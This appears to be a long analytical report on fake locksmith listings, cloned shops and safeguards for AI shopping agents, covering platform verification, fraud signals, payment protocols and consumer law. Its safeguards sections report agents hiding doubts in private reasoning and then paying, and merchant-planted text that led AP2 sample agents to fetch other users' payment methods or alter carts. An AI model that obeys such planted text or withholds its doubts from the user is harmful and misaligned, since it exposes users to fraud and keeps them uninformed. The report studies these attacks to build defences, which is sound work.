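Phone verification is weaker for a new business, since a fraudster can get a number for almost nothing. Google therefore offered it only for existing listings that had no owner and whose phone number came from a source Google trusted. An automated call gave a code to whoever answered. Apple does much the same for locations already on its maps, calling the number on record with a four-digit code. This makes it harder to hijack a real shop's listing, but it doesn't help if the number on record was already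 a fraudster's.

Google now also verifies free listings by video. According to Google's *Verify your business with a video recording*, the owner films at least 30 seconds in one unedited take, live from a phone. A locksmith without a shop has to show where he works (nearby street signs, for instance), his tools, and something only the business would control, such as a branded van that he unlocks. Instead of the van he can show a business permit, but he can also show an invoice, which anyone can make up, so the video doesn't establish that he has a locksmith's licence.

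Requiring a video makes it more expensive to place fake listings in hundreds of towns, because a fraudster can't film a street in Houston from another state. For a single listing, the cost is modest. The fake locksmith in the earlier example took in about $117 a day in overcharges, so if we guess that an accomplice would charge $200 to make the video, the listing would earn that back in under two days. The sellers Google sued in 2023 allegedly passed live video calls by reusing the same props for different trades.

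### What a locksmith has to show today

Google's strictest checks apply to businesses that advertise. Its Local Services Ads promote local firms in search results, and Google charges the firms when a customer gets in touch. Google's *Business screening and verification requirements* for these ads puts locksmiths in an "urgent" category along with plumbers, electricians, and heating and garage door firms. A locksmith business must pass background checks that cover the company, its owner and the workers it sends out. It also needs liability insurance and any licence the state requires. Screening takes three to four weeks on average.

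Locksmiths in the US and Canada must also pass Google's Advanced Verification to buy Local Services Ads or ordinary search ads. Google reviews the firm's state registrations, licences and advertising account, and records a video interview. It may repeat the process every 12 months, or sooner if the firm moves or changes its website.

Some of the rules that come with Advanced Verification target bait-and-switch pricing. Locksmiths can't mention a call-out fee or a starting price in text ads, and any price they present to customers must include all fees and taxes. If the price varies, they must give a range that covers the most a customer could expect to pay. The £39 advertisements in the British cases would break these rules, but Google doesn't require Advanced Verification of locksmiths in Britain. The rules are also hard to enforce when a dispatcher quotes one price by phone and a worker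 demands another at the door.

Yelp, a US review site and business directory, screens new pages and treats locksmiths as high-risk. In 2025 it rejected more than 50,700 potential new business pages in the US and Canada for spam-like behaviour, 29% more than in 2024, and credited the rise to better screening of emergency trades. It also removed over 1,340 pages linked to deceitful lead generators. Its report on that work doesn't mention any document that every locksmith must provide. Yelp introduced a licence badge in 2019. According to *Yelp adds 'Verified Licenses' for local providers to lineup of paid products*, from Search Engine Land, the badge cost a dollar a day and Yelp's staff checked each licence by hand, in seven states. Because the badge was optional, a page without one could belong to an unlicensed locksmith or to a licensed one who didn't want to pay.

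Apple checks the organisation behind a new location using a business identification number, control of a web domain or a link to an app in its store. It also asks for an official document such as a business licence, a sales tax permit or a lease. These requirements aren't specific to locksmiths. They would stop someone who has made up a company, but probably not someone willing to register a real one and then overcharge people.

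| Where the locksmith appears | What the platform asks for | What that leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Google, free listing | Typically a video of the area, the tools and something only the business controls | Licence, insurance, honest pricing |
| Google, advertisement in the US | Background checks, insurance, any required licence, a recorded interview | Whether the final bill matches the quote |
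| Yelp | Screening of new pages, with extra attention to emergency trades | Licence, unless the firm has had it checked |
| Apple Maps | Proof of the organisation, or a call to the number on record | Competence, locksmith's licence, honest pricing |

### What Google's badge certifies

Firms that pass the Local Services Ads screening for their category get a "Google Verified" badge. Google (2025) announced that this badge would replace several older ones, including Google Guaranteed and Google Screened, from October 2025. The checks are extensive for a US locksmith, but Google requires no insurance of a snow removal firm and no licence of a tutor. Because the checks vary by trade, an agent comparing firms would need to know which ones each firm's badge covers.

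The badge also gives customers slightly less protection than one of its predecessors, Google Guaranteed, under which customers who booked through the ads could get refunds. Google discontinued those refunds in late 2025 and now tells advertisers that it won't help settle disputes with their customers. The change may also remove an incentive to vet firms carefully, since Google no longer loses money on a refund when it verifies a bad one.

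### Edits, reviews and public warnings

Verifying a business only at the start is of limited use if the business can change afterwards. Some fake locksmiths, for example, moved across the country after verification. Google may now ask owners to verify again after an edit. Samantaray announced that Google also began emailing owners in April 2026 about important edits suggested by others, so that owners could review them before publication. This should make listings harder to hijack, but only if their owners have verified them and read their email.

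Yelp filters reviews with software that its staff can't override for a particular business. Of about 22 million reviews posted in 2025, the software recommended roughly 70% and did not recommend 17%. Staff removed another 11%, up from 4% in 2023. Only recommended reviews count towards a business's star rating, according to Yelp (2024). A forger therefore needs accounts that look like real customers', which takes more work than posting five-star reviews. Honest businesses presumably lose some true reviews as well, especially from customers who rarely post.

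In 2025, Yelp also removed more than 889,800 accounts that were part of airline phone support scams, and these made up most of the increase in its account closures. The fraudsters who plant airline phone numbers evidently work on too large a scale for any manual check to keep up.

Public warnings let a platform act against a business without deleting its listing. When Yelp finds that someone has paid for reviews, or that many suspicious ones came from a single internet address, it can put a notice over the reviews and link to the evidence. It placed 491 such notices in 2025. A warning can hurt a business more than removing the fake reviews, which at worst leaves the business where it started.

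In April 2026, Google introduced a similar-looking banner with a different meaning. It appears when a listing receives a sudden burst of spam reviews and Google pauses new reviews. The business may well be the victim of review extortion, so an agent that counted every warning banner against a business would penalize honest locksmiths for being attacked.

### How many honest locksmiths a rule would catch

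Platforms also look for traits that are common among fake listings and rare among real ones. One is an internet phone number, which 90.6% of abusive US locksmith listings and 33.7% of active ones had in the data from Huang and colleagues. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a signal:

odds after = odds before × (share of fakes with the signal / share of honest listings with it)

On an average day, 42.7% of US locksmith listings were abusive, so the odds that a listing was fake were 0.427/0.573, or about 0.745. An internet phone number multiplies those odds by 0.906/0.337, or about 2.69. A locksmith with an internet number therefore has 2 to 1 odds of being fake, which is a 67% chance.

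If Google had banned these numbers, then out of 1,000 locksmith listings (427 fake and 573 honest), it would have removed 387 fake and 193 honest ones, leaving 40 fakes among 420 listings. A customer's chance of picking a fake at random would have fallen from 42.7% to just under 10%, but a third of honest locksmiths would have lost their listings. The benefit would probably have shrunk as fraudsters switched to other kinds of number.

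The same rule would work badly for other contractors, such as plumbers and electricians. Internet phone numbers appeared on 67.4% of their abusive listings and 16.7% of their active ones, a stronger signal than for locksmiths. But only 0.7% of these contractors' listings were abusive, so a listing with an internet number had about a 3% chance of being fake, and a ban would remove about 35 honest businesses for each fake one.

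Several other signals are more reliable for locksmiths. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each signal, starting from 42.7%. The results for the address signals are approximate because those signals cover only listings verified by mail.

| Signal | Abusive locksmiths | Active locksmiths | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet phone number | 90.6% | 33.7% | 67% |
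| Moved to another postal code | 80.4% | 9.7% | 86% |
| Switched from an unrelated trade | 16.8% | 1.6% | 89% |
| Verified at an address with ten or more listings | 31.2% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Verified at a UPS store | 17.0% | 0.4% | 97% |

The signals that wrongly remove the fewest honest locksmiths also miss most of the fakes. A rule against UPS store addresses would have removed about one honest locksmith in 250, but only one fake in six. Combining signals helps less than the table suggests, because they overlap. Of the listings verified at heavily shared addresses, 92.1% also changed postal code, so checking for that change as well adds little information.

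Shared addresses are much weaker evidence of abuse when the trade is unknown. Across all US businesses, 66.2% of the listings at addresses with 11 to 100 listings weren't abusive, since many were in places like office buildings. Banning them would have removed about two honest businesses for each fake. At addresses with more than 100 listings, nearly all were abusive, so a limit there would have affected very few honest businesses. Google instead limited how quickly it sends postcards to any one address, ignoring suite numbers so that variations count as the same address. A limit on shared phone numbers would have worked badly because large chains often list one number for every branch. A listing that shared its number with 99 others had only a 26.9% chance of being abusive.

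A weak signal is better used to decide which businesses get a second check. If Google asked every locksmith with an internet phone number for proof of a licence or registration, the 193 honest ones would spend an hour providing it instead of losing their listings. Some would still fail because they lack the paperwork or their state doesn't license locksmiths. According to Locksmith Ledger's *Google & Locksmiths*, Google already suspends or removes reputable firms, some of them decades old, whose owners can't keep up with its guidelines. The magazine is written for locksmiths and takes their side, but Huang and colleagues' figures make the claim believable.

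### Booking only from a partner's directory

A platform can limit an agent to businesses that somebody has already admitted, rather than clean up an open map. Google took a step in this direction in November 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*, reported that AI Mode had begun adding booking buttons to home services results in the US. The buttons come from Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall Pro and Jobber, with ServiceTitan to follow.

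Among these partners, Angi and Thumbtack run directories that match customers with tradespeople, while Housecall Pro and Jobber mainly sell software for scheduling jobs and sending invoices. A firm that pays for this software is probably a working business, but the subscription doesn't show that the firm is licensed.

Some firms reach Local Services Ads through a partner network. Google's *How providers qualify for Local Services Ads* explains that Google relies on the partner's procedures to screen these firms instead of screening them itself. If Google treats AI Mode's partners the same way, the standard a business has to meet will depend on which partner provides the booking button.

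A partner's check can also be narrower than customers assume. In 2020 a California appeals court upheld a preliminary order restricting advertisements by HomeAdvisor, which belongs to Angi. The advertisements could have led people to think that HomeAdvisor ran background checks on whoever came to the house, but it checked firms' owners, not their employees. A check like this may not cover the locksmith who comes to help a locked-out tenant.

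Ratings inside a directory may not help an agent choose between businesses. An economist at the FTC found that 96% of a sample of businesses on HomeAdvisor had at least four stars, compared with 59% on Google and 32% on Yelp. Yelp publicised these figures, which make it look better than its competitors. HomeAdvisor's ratings may be higher because it admitted better firms. Even so, an agent can't learn much from a four-star rating when almost every business has one.

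When agents can book only businesses that have joined a partner directory, honest small firms face fees and lose some independence. Some directories charge for each customer enquiry, and *Google AI Mode Adds Booking & Quote Links For Home Services* (Southern, 2026) discussed the partners' lead fees when the links appeared. In 2023 the FTC ordered HomeAdvisor to pay up to $7.2 million over allegations that it had misled tradespeople about the quality of the leads it sold. A locksmith who would rather rely on word of mouth could refuse to join, but he would have no booking button, and an agent that needs one would skip him.

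I expect closed supply to reduce invented firms more than it reduces overcharging. A directory that has a business's bank details and a record of its jobs can expel the business and make it hard for it to return. But a directory that earns money from each enquiry has a reason to keep a busy firm that overcharges, unless customers complain enough to make the firm a liability.

### Using complaints when nobody can check the truth

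A platform can rarely tell whether a locksmith needed to drill a lock. It can count complaints, but satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake and cheated ones often stay silent. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with this problem and looked for a penalty that would hurt dishonest sellers but not honest ones.

The sellers were AI models that wrote product listings, using real brands' catalogues, and competed for buyers. When the researchers put them under competitive pressure, they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, depending on the model, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The simulated platform never saw which features were real. It saw only the complaint rate D and the seller's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1, and reduced the reputation each round by:

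penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform tolerates, set slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints against honest sellers. The λ term makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because the researchers assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less about each lie. A lower reputation then reduced the seller's sales.

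Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint, 96% under three established reputation systems, and 89% when the researchers removed the forgiven threshold from their own rule. This rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

The penalty alone barely made the sellers more honest. It protected buyers mostly by moving sales away from the sellers that lied. Lying fell sharply only when sellers whose reputation had dropped also received a note suggesting that they reconsider their recent changes. A human fraudster doesn't need such a reminder, so we can learn little about locksmiths from this part of the result.

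The threshold matters more for them, because it lets a careful cheat operate just below it. The largest share of customers he can cheat without any penalty is:

(τ − false complaint rate) / (share of cheated customers who complain − false complaint rate)

If the false complaint rate is 5% and the complaint threshold is 7.5%, which are close to the study's values, a trader can cheat one in ten customers without exceeding the threshold when 30% of cheated customers complain. If only 7.5% complain, he can cheat every customer. Trading Standards Scotland suspects "huge under-reporting" of rogue traders, so the second case is plausible. A platform could catch more cheating by asking every customer what the firm quoted and what it charged, instead of waiting for complaints.

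The simulated sellers also kept the same identity throughout. Someone whose fake listing lasts only about a week can start again under another name with a clean record. Reputation penalties therefore work only where verification makes a new identity hard to get.

### Which results an agent can read

An agent benefits from a licence check only if it can find the result. Google shows its badge and the relevant checks on a firm's Local Services Ads profile, and says the badge may also appear elsewhere where it would help customers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Service Ads Verified Section Details* (2026) described a test in which these profiles displayed phrases such as "Passed License Check". An agent that opens the profile could read them. But Google's calling software chooses firms by their ordinary local ranking, and a licence check isn't among the three main factors that Google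 names for that ranking.

A missing verification result is hard to interpret. A locksmith without a Google badge may have failed the screening or never bought an advertisement. Apple records the date it verified a location but doesn't show that date to customers. Yelp's warnings are easier to use because Yelp has published an index of the businesses that received them since 2023, which an agent could search before making a call.

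Agents from other companies are probably at a disadvantage because Google can connect its own assistant to everything it holds on a business, while Muse or a Dot may see only the public page. They would gain most from a plain record on each listing that gives the type of check, its date, who carried it out and the licence number. The licence number is the most valuable part because an agent can look it up in the state's register instead of trusting the platform. The agent should also compare the name and phone number in the register with those on the listing, since a fraudster can copy both a real locksmith's name and his licence number.

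## Safeguards in the agent and in the payment

A licence number on a listing protects users only if the agent looks it up, and the agents that Wu and colleagues tested made few checks unless prompted. Developers can build such checks into the software around the model, to run before the agent chooses a vendor and again before it commits the user to a booking or purchase. Payment companies can limit the damage at the point of payment.

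### Screening what vendors write

Vendors who try to talk a model into choosing them tend to write like salesmen. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, built a filter that looks for this. A language model reads each candidate's description and scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads step by step to a verdict. With m as the highest of the five scores, the overall score is:

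S = max(weighted average of the five scores, 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65))

The second term counts only when m is at least 0.65. The platform moves any description with a score of 0.55 or more to the bottom of the ranking. A description with one device at 0.8 scores 0.59 and is therefore moved, but a seller can avoid this by keeping all five devices at 0.5. Two other checks, which need less computation, look for gibberish and for text stuffed with search terms.

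The researchers tried the filter on 1,152 attack texts that a program had optimised to promote Amazon products and web passages. It caught 89.6% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three. On a smaller set, the filter and cutting every description to 500 characters each blocked 104 of 105 successful attacks. But cutting descriptions pushed 4.5% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the filter.

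Even a 1.2% error rate would flag many honest listings in a large catalogue. If 100 of 10,000 listings contained such text, the filter would flag about 93 of those and 119 honest ones. Yu and colleagues record which device triggered each flag, so a seller has something to appeal against. The filter also needs an extra model call for every candidate.

The filter is designed to ignore whether a claim is true, which is the bigger limitation for someone hiring a locksmith. Its instructions treat a single plain certification as normal, so a locksmith who invents one licence and mentions it once should pass. It flagged under 3% of descriptions with added statistics. It was also weaker on web passages, catching 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the reviews. The SIREN experiment planted its invented rankings on web pages. One older model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the items and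 did the judging, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. The filter already runs at TopCited.ai, a company involved in the research.

### Taking facts from the right place

The most direct defence against planted phone numbers is to take contact details only from the company's own website. An agent that does this can ignore a false number no matter how many PDFs repeat it.

It is hard to know which website is the company's own. If the agent finds it through the same search that returned the false number, it gains little. Better sources would be the confirmation email for an existing booking, or a platform's record of which business controls which domain. The rule wouldn't have given Marcia Hannon a working number, since the one on her ticket was dead, but it would have kept her from calling the fraudster. It puts almost no burden on an airline, but many sole traders have no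 website at all.

Checking a listing's phone number against the business's own website does nothing to stop a fake locksmith who owns the domain and publishes his real number there. Checking a licence register works much better, at least where the trade requires a licence. A register check still misses licensed locksmiths who overcharge, and it misses anyone who copies a real licence number unless the agent also compares phone numbers. It will sometimes reject an honest firm whose entry is out of date or under another trading name. Where no register exists, as for British locksmiths, the agent has to skip the check or reject everybody.

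### A warning and a second look

Wu and colleagues tested a much simpler safeguard. They added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. They ran the same tasks with and without this sentence on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash.

With the warning sentence, agents fell for the scam in under 2% of attempts, down from about 25%. On tasks involving a payment, the share fell from 34% to 2%. The share of attempts in which the agent stopped and warned the user rose by 25 percentage points. Of the 132 attempts in which the agent had previously named a risk and paid anyway, 130 now ended in a warning to the user. Those agents could evidently already recognize the problem, and the sentence seems to have made clear that they were allowed to stop. Telling agents that the payments were real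 didn't have this effect, since it turned 77 failures into warnings but also 61 warnings into failures.

With the warning, the three models completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate sites, down 3 percentage points from all 159 without it. Qwen3.8 Flash accounted for four of the five failures. If one shopping trip in a hundred leads to a scam site, then over 1,000 trips the warning would prevent about 2.4 frauds and block about 31 honest purchases, or 13 for every fraud prevented. That seems a good trade if the agent returns each blocked purchase to the user and explains why it was blocked, because she can check the site herself and buy anyway. The estimate is rough, since it rests on five failed tasks and on scam sites that all showed a warning sign.

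A developer could also add a fraud check, in which the model inspects the site in a fresh session before any payment and decides only whether it is a scam. When Wu and colleagues asked models this question directly, they recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. If the added check did equally well, it would cut the deception rate from 22% to about 1%, though nobody has tested the two steps in sequence. The models also wrongly flagged an average of about 4% of legitimate sites.

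Such a check might hurt honest but amateurish shops most. In the original test, agents stopped 817 times before the decisive evidence was on screen, presumably because the site already looked wrong. The checker should read the site directly rather than rely on the shopping agent's account, although this exposes it to any instructions hidden in the page. Using the warning and the check together would probably help less than multiplying their success rates suggests, because a fake shop convincing enough to get past one may well get past the other.

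### What the user approves

Asking the user to confirm a purchase stops mistakes she can see. If she wanted one lamp and the cart has two, or the price has doubled, she'll probably notice.

User confirmation is a much weaker safeguard when the user sees only the agent's summary, because ScamWorld's agents often recorded their doubts only in their private reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely wrote anything before the final step. A user could therefore get a request to approve a rental deposit with no sign that the agent had doubts about the landlord.

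A better approval screen would show facts the model hasn't rewritten, such as the seller's full web address, the name on the receiving account and the source of the phone number. It would also show any concern that appears in the agent's reasoning. Each approval takes attention, though, and someone who gets several requests a day will soon approve them without reading.

For a repair job, the screen should also show the written total for parts, labour and tax. This has the same drawbacks as the binding total in the earlier comparison of quotes, including that a business can lie about it, but it gives the customer a figure to show the repairer at the door.

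### How agent payments work

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present goes roughly like this:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
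2. An approval screen shows the checkout to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. This screen must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. Her approval creates two signed mandates, one for the merchant and one for the wallet that holds her card. Both contain a short code computed from the signed checkout, so nobody can change the cart afterwards without invalidating them.
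4. The wallet checks its mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase.
5. The merchant compares the other mandate with the checkout it signed, its payment processor takes the money, and the shopping agent gets signed receipts for the order and the payment.

In the autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits in advance and is not present for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The limits can include allowed merchants, acceptable items and a budget. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the wallet check the purchase against the limits.

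This mode arrived with version 0.2 in April 2026. Further work on the standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. AP2 is still more of a design than a service. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test for their August study, *Beyond the Mandate*, and had to build their own. In UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the mandates apply only when both the business and the platform support them.

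Visa's *Security and Trust* describes replacing the card number with a token that only an authorised agent can use, and checking each purchase against the user's instructions as it happens. The user can preset dollar limits, kinds of merchant or approval prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Payment Expert (2026) reported that Visa also launched a Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets agents before approving them, and approved agents can then identify themselves to shops, which might otherwise block them as malicious bots.

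Mastercard's counterpart, Verifiable Intent, produces proof of what the user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classes it as evidence for settling disputes after a purchase, so it can't prevent a bad one.

OpenAI has changed its approach to payments more than once. Under its 2025 checkout protocol, the agent sent an order straight to the shop's checkout and paid with a token for that merchant and amount. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* that OpenAI retired the resulting product, Instant Checkout, in March 2026. It was prone to errors, and few merchants wanted to pay its 4% fee. In June, Visa connected its network to ChatGPT, promising spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants.

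On November 13 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first for Pro subscribers in the US. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents pay without seeing the card details, businesses can accept the payments through their existing systems, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. Each purchase requires a security check, which *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a Face ID scan.

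### Permission to pay and an honest seller

These schemes mostly establish that the user, or an agent acting for her, authorised a payment. This protects her against card thieves and shops against customers who falsely deny a purchase. They don't show that the seller will send anything. A cloned shop can sign a checkout for a lamp that doesn't exist, the user can approve it with a face scan, and every signature will be valid. Visa's approval of merchants is the main exception, and its value depends on how strict the vetting is.

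A valid signature doesn't show that the agent chose well. Louck and colleagues ran three attacks on AP2's sample shopping agents, which used their default small Gemini models. In each attack, a merchant put misleading text in its product listings.

| What the text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build a cart that differed from what the user was shown | 56% |
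| Pick a dearer product because of one claim about stock or product lineage | 73.3% |

The third attack contained no instruction that a model could refuse, and it worked on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, so training can apparently help models resist it.

AP2's designers assume that any agent may act against its user's interests, and they rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the harm. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty, and an empty list blocks nothing. AP2 also relies on the merchant to check the cart against the list of allowed merchants, and a fraudulent merchant could skip that check. The wallet's separate check of the payment is therefore the more important one. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists limits on who may receive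 the money among the rules that the AP2 specification does not enforce.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence that compares the cart with the listing the agent saw and ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it. It blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms. The third attack left no discrepancy to detect, so the defence prompts the user to confirm any spending she hasn't authorised. If she states a budget at the start, these extra confirmations aren't needed.

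### Caps, held payments and guarantees

A spending cap limits the loss but doesn't make fraud less likely. Cloned shops advertise huge discounts, so their prices will usually fall under the cap. In ScamWorld, agents that had voiced a concern were no more or less likely to go ahead when the user had set a budget. The cap should cover the whole task, since a limit on each payment lets a seller charge several times. If the cap is too tight, the agent will miss honest offers priced slightly above it.

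A card token that works for only one merchant prevents a fake shop from copying the card details and spending elsewhere. The fraudster still receives the payment that the user approved, because his shop is the merchant on the token.

Holding the money until the goods arrive would deal with that, unless the agent confirms delivery too early, as some did in the simulated second-hand market, or the fraudster sends a worthless parcel to generate a tracking number. It also makes honest sellers wait for their money and requires someone to settle disputes.

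A seller can also put up a deposit that he loses if his claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated market that had only buyer ratings with one that also offered these deposits, called warrants. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. A seller earned $4 on a genuine high-quality item and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. With a warrant, he also staked $8, which a deceived buyer could claim by paying $1 to challenge him. On these figures, cheating under a warrant earns less than honest high-quality trade once more than a quarter of deceived buyers challenge, since 6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4.

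| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better. In the market with only ratings, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the simulation, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Operators of fake listings similarly cheat customers and come back under new names.

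These results depend a good deal on the set-up. In versions where sellers faced financial pressure and could message each other, markets with only ratings had 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, fewer than the main test had with warrants. Warrants cut this to one or none under two kinds of pressure, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 during a price war. The platform also fixed prices and could verify quality after a sale, whereas nobody can verify afterwards whether a lock needed drilling.

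A locksmith could still put up a deposit to back his quoted price, because anyone can compare a bill with a quote. If he gains $320 by billing $450 after promising $130, the deposit has to exceed about $1,067 to make cheating unprofitable when 30% of cheated customers make a claim, but only about $356 when 90% do. An agent that holds the quote and asks the user for the final bill could file the claim for her. More cheated customers would then claim, so honest locksmiths wouldn't have to tie up as much money.

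### One locksmith job and one cloned shop

That locksmith is the bait-and-switch firm from the earlier comparison of quotes, where the cheapest honest firm willing to fix its price would have charged $160. Suppose it has a fake local address and a plain website. The cloned shop copies a furnishings retailer, offers a $200 lamp for $40, never ships it and tries to reuse the customer's card.

| Safeguard | Fake locksmith | Cloned shop |
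|---|---|---|
| Screening vendor text | Misses him, since a plain listing makes no argument | Misses it, since the text is an honest shop's |
| Company's own domain | Misses him, since his site gives the same number | Stops it if the agent knows the real address |
| Licence register | Stops him where locksmiths need licences, unless he copies one | Doesn't apply |
| Warning or fraud check | Untested | Probably stops it |
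| Written total | Misses the lie, but gives the tenant a figure to insist on | Misses it, since the shop charges the price it shows |
| User confirmation | Misses him, since the name and price look normal | Helps if the screen shows the web address |
| One-merchant token | Caps the card payment at $130, if he accepts it | Stops reuse of the card, but the $40 is gone |
| Money held until completion | Helps if he accepts it | Saves the $40 |
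| Deposit from the seller | Deters him if it is large enough | Only helps if the agent refuses sellers without one |

For the shop, the domain check and the one-merchant token together leave at most $40 at risk. The domain check fails for a retailer like Russell & Bromley, whose real site disappeared when the business collapsed. Only the fraud check can then stop the purchase, and if it misses the fraud, the customer needs a held payment or a refund to get her $40 back.

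In the locksmith example, a customer in a place without a licence register could still lose $290, the difference between the locksmith's bill and the honest firm's. A payment token limited to $130 would help her refuse the higher bill, but he could demand the rest in cash or leave after drilling out the lock. If he left, she would have paid $130, be left with a door that won't lock, and need to hire a second locksmith.

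## Consumer law and who bears the loss

When the safeguards fail, the law determines who bears the loss. In the earlier example of the bait-and-switch locksmith, his listing gives a false address and his website claims a licence he doesn't have. The tenant's agent reads both, gets his promise to do the whole job for $130, and books him. He then bills the tenant $450, and she pays it, though the cheapest honest firm would have charged $160.

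How much the customer can recover depends on which claim she brings. For breach of contract, a court compares the price she was charged with the price she was promised, which gives $320. For deceit, an English court would put her where she would have been if the trader hadn't lied. She would have hired the honest firm, so she would recover $290. Many US states also allow $320 for fraud.

The locksmith owes the tenant this money. If nobody can find him, the loss falls on the platform that published his listing, the company that provides the agent, the payment firm or the tenant herself. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for customers who read sellers' claims themselves.

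### The locksmith's own liability

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim misled anybody.

Two FTC rules from 2024 cover more specific conduct. One bans posing as a real business or government agency, which is exactly what scammers do when they plant fake airline numbers. It probably fits an invented locksmith less well, since no real firm is being impersonated. The other bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of winning refunds for consumers. The rules matter mainly because the agency can still seek refunds, as well as civil penalties, from people who break a specific rule.

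Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. It treats fake reviews as unfair in every case. It also requires an advertised price to include all unavoidable charges, so a firm can't advertise a job at £39 if every customer has to pay more.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a similar test, plus a list of practices that are always unfair, such as posting false reviews or falsely claiming official approval. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive covers traders' conduct before, during and after a sale, so it applies to the quote, the drilling and the invoice. The Commission proposes to replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance.

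Under ordinary contract law, a British customer who never agreed on a price with the locksmith owes only a reasonable one. EU and British law also usually give people 14 days to cancel a service bought at a distance. This right doesn't cover urgent repair visits that the customer requested, but she may still be able to cancel extras she didn't ask for, such as a second lock.

Licensing laws apply whether a person or an AI agent does the hiring, so an unregistered locksmith in Connecticut breaks the law either way. California goes further with building contractors by letting customers recover everything they paid to one who lacked a required licence, even if the work was good.

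### Whether a claim that only software read can mislead a consumer

Suppose the false licence appears only in a part of the website that software reads, and the agent books the locksmith without mentioning the licence to the customer. On a literal reading of the law, he hasn't deceived a consumer, because the FTC's test is about consumers acting reasonably and the British and EU tests are about the average consumer.

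Often this won't matter, because the agent will only be relaying the locksmith's lie when it tells the tenant he is licensed, and she will act on it.

The law is harder to apply when the agent books without consulting the consumer. Under the British and EU tests, the claim must be likely to cause the consumer to make a decision she otherwise wouldn't have made, and here her only decision was to use the agent. The best answer is probably that the booking still counts as her decision. A locksmith who wants to hold her to the contract can hardly argue that she never decided to hire him. Common law courts have long treated a lie told to someone's human agent as a lie told to that person. They would have to extend this principle to software, which isn't a legal person, but that isn't a big step.

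Criminal law has dealt with the deception of machines before. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without a human involved. Lawmakers were thinking of devices like card terminals, but the wording also seems to fit a web page aimed at AI agents. In Germany, ordinary fraud requires that a human be misled, so lawmakers added a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986. The Regensburg broker's case wouldn't have needed the computer fraud offence, because customers saw the inflated invoices themselves.

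Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader says or writes to a consumer about the business becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding whether to enter it. If only the consumer's agent read the claim and took it into account, the consumer would have to persuade a judge that the agent's reading counts as their own.

Hidden instructions are harder for consumer law to address than hidden claims, because an instruction like "Put this firm first" isn't false and so is hard to call deceptive. The FTC could call it unfair instead, since US law also bans practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid. European law is less prepared for hidden instructions. Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the EU protects consumers from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting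 for them.

The Commission's proposal may not close this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the proposal's general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". A court could apply the second part to text that steers a consumer's agent, but the drafters again referred to consumers rather than their agents.

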